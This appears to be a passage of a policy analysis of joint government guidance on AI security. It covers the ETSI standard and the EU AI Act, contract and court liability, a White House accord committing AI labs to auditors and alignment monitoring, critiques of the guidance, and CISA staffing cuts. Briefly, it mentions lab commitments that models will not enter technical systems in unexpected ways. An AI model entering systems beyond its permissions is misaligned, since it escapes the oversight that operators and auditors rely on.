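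The standard explains how its roles fit the EU's AI Act. A developer can be a "provider" under the Act, and an operator can be a "deployer", or a provider if it changes the system. This makes it easier to use the standard alongside the law, but following one doesn't prove compliance with the other.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the ETSI standard as the first global one to set minimum security requirements for AI across its whole life and supply chain. For most companies, ETSI's companion specification for assessing conformance is a more practical advance. The 2023 guidelines contain no test for when a provider has done enough, so two honest auditors could easily disagree.

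### Contracts, insurers and courts

An organisation that adopts the standard has to investigate its outside providers and should ensure that they follow it too. A voluntary standard can therefore spread from customer to supplier through contracts, though mainly where the customer is large enough to insist.

Military contracts could have the same effect. The NSA wrote its two documents partly for companies that supply the US military, but the documents add nothing to those companies' contracts. The aircraft parts manufacturer has to store its model's weights in a restricted zone only if a customer or a law requires it. In January 2026, the Trump administration removed one possible way to get software sellers to follow the guidance in wider federal purchasing when it withdrew the government-wide requirement for them to attest to their security.

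An insurer could ask applicants whether they use particular controls and charge more if they don't. This would work best for controls the insurer can check, such as phishing-resistant logins. Asking "Do you follow the Five Eyes guidance?" would be nearly useless, because the documents don't define what following them means.

Courts could use the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Some American judges compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the harm it would probably have prevented, and find a company careless if

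B < P × L

where P is the reduction in the chance of an accident and L is the loss. Suppose separating an AI agent's right to read invoices from its right to pay them costs $20,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $5 million fraud from 2% to 1%. The precaution then saves an expected $50,000, and a company that skipped it would have a hard time defending itself. The guidance could help a victim prove that the danger and the remedy were public knowledge.

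A company that didn't follow the guidance could be held liable even if few others followed it. In a 1932 case about the tug *T. J. Hooper*, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied them. A company can still argue that a control didn't suit its system, and this is easier to argue because the agencies word their guidance in general terms and don't rank the controls by priority.

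### The White House deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a two-page voluntary accord. Mascellino describes four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, with deadlines announced on 3 December. Each company committed to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the board committee's meeting by the same day.

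There is no sign that these deadlines draw on the joint guidance. Neither Mascellino's account of the accord nor the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published in The Jerusalem Post, mentions it. The accord and the guidance cover only some of the same subjects. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including biological and chemical risks, which the agencies hardly discuss. The promise that models won't enter technical systems in unexpected ways is closer to the May 2026 agent guidance, but the companies' own incidents that summer more likely prompted it.

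The auditors could still use the guidance. They may start work a month before the companies' minimum standards are due, and they will need something to audit against. If each company writes its own standards, one could pass an audit with controls that another would consider inadequate. EN 304 223 would give all six companies the same baseline for security, though not for alignment or dangerous capabilities. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

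### The main criticisms

The oldest complaint about the guidance is that it is too general, which is how Reuters described the 2023 recommendations on the day they came out. This is partly excusable, because the agencies were writing for 18 countries and for products ranging from spam filters to chatbots. Later documents are more specific, and the British implementation guide was written because readers wanted more detail. The complaint is still fair wherever the agencies recommend a control without saying how to tell whether it works.

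Much of the advice also repeats material from NIST, OWASP and MITRE. DSIT lists 13 sources beside its Code's principle on designing for security alone. Agreement between so many organisations is reassuring, and a small company can save time by reading one document instead of 13, but only if the new document replaces the old ones. DSIT, however, wants organisations to treat the AI Code as an addendum to its software code, and refers them to further guidance on governance and data protection.

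A more serious weakness is that the agencies rank few controls by value. The European standard is no better, and a company that can afford only five of its 49 "shall" provisions gets no help in choosing them. The right order may depend on the organisation. The retailer should start by limiting which customer records its assistant can reach, while the aircraft parts manufacturer should start by isolating its model. The agencies could therefore write several short lists, as RAND did when it sorted measures by type of attacker. The heads of the Five Eyes agencies also managed to put basic security first in their June 2026 statement.

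Small organisations face a further problem because much of the work costs about the same whatever their size. If each of the 49 provisions takes two days of a specialist's time at £500 a day, the bill is

49 × 2 × £500 = £49,000

which is 4.9% of turnover for a company that takes in £1 million a year and 0.005% for one that takes in £1 billion. These are invented costs, and some provisions won't apply to a small company. ETSI also allows operators to consider cost when they choose controls, and asks only for "proportionate" protection of confidential weights and data. This flexibility makes the standard affordable, but it also gives a careless company an excuse.

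Finally, critics can point out that AI changes faster than official documents. The European standard, published in December 2025, cites no outside work dated after 2024. It cites both a 2022 draft and the final 2023 version of NIST's risk framework, and it never mentions AI agents. Its rule that an AI system should get only the permissions it needs still applies to agents, though. General advice lasts longer than specific advice, so if agencies fix the first complaint by being more specific, their guidance will go out of date sooner unless they update it more often.

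The agencies can update their guidance quickly when they want to. The expanded version of the Australian centre's supply chain guidance came out five months after the original. The later joint documents mostly add to the earlier ones, so age alone is no reason to discard the 2023 guidelines.

### Who will keep the documents current

CISA, which co-led two of the six documents, has lost much of its staff. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had resigned or lost their jobs since Trump took office. In August 2026, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, to examine the effects. They wrote that little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge.

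CISA has begun to rebuild. It planned to hire about 300 people, and in September roughly 250 candidates were waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Operational teams and regional staff are first in line for hiring, so hiring people who write guidance may have to wait. In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio to lead the agency. LoSapio is the security chief of Palantir, one of the companies that helped with the 2023 guidelines. By then CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*).

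The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would shrink CISA again, though estimates of the cut differ. CyberScoop (2026) found $707 million in one budget document and $361 million in another, and suggested that they might use different starting points. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) explains that about $700 million in programme cuts comes to roughly $360 million after internal transfers and other adjustments. Cybersecurity Dive puts the reduction at $386 million and 867 posts (23%), which would leave 2,865 employees. Many of the posts were already vacant.

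The budget request would close CISA's division that works with outside organisations, including its international affairs team. Without that team, people with other jobs would have to negotiate joint guidance with agencies in other countries and collect their approval. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the request would also remove 71 field advisers and could mean 240 fewer tests of infrastructure operators' defences, a cut of about 60%. Small utilities that can't afford consultants would lose some of the free help that makes the advice usable. These cuts are still a proposal, and Congress decides how much money CISA gets.

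A presidential order in June 2026 gave CISA, NIST and the White House science office 60 days to set up a classified process for testing advanced models, according to Defense One (2026). The order also relied on the Tech Force, a government recruitment scheme, to find more cyber staff, but the scheme had hired only ten people by late May.

The cuts haven't stopped CISA from publishing. It co-led the operational technology principles in December 2025 and signed the agent guidance in May 2026, so its absence from the March 2026 supply chain document is poor evidence of a staff shortage. The cuts are more likely to affect updates to old documents, because people are slower to notice a missed update than CISA's absence from a new document.

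Australia's centre can do part of this work, and it has apparently led or co-led the three most recent technical documents. But it can't revise CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, the American checklist to which the NSA linked many of its April 2024 recommendations. If CISA doesn't keep the checklist current, those links will take readers in all five countries to outdated advice.
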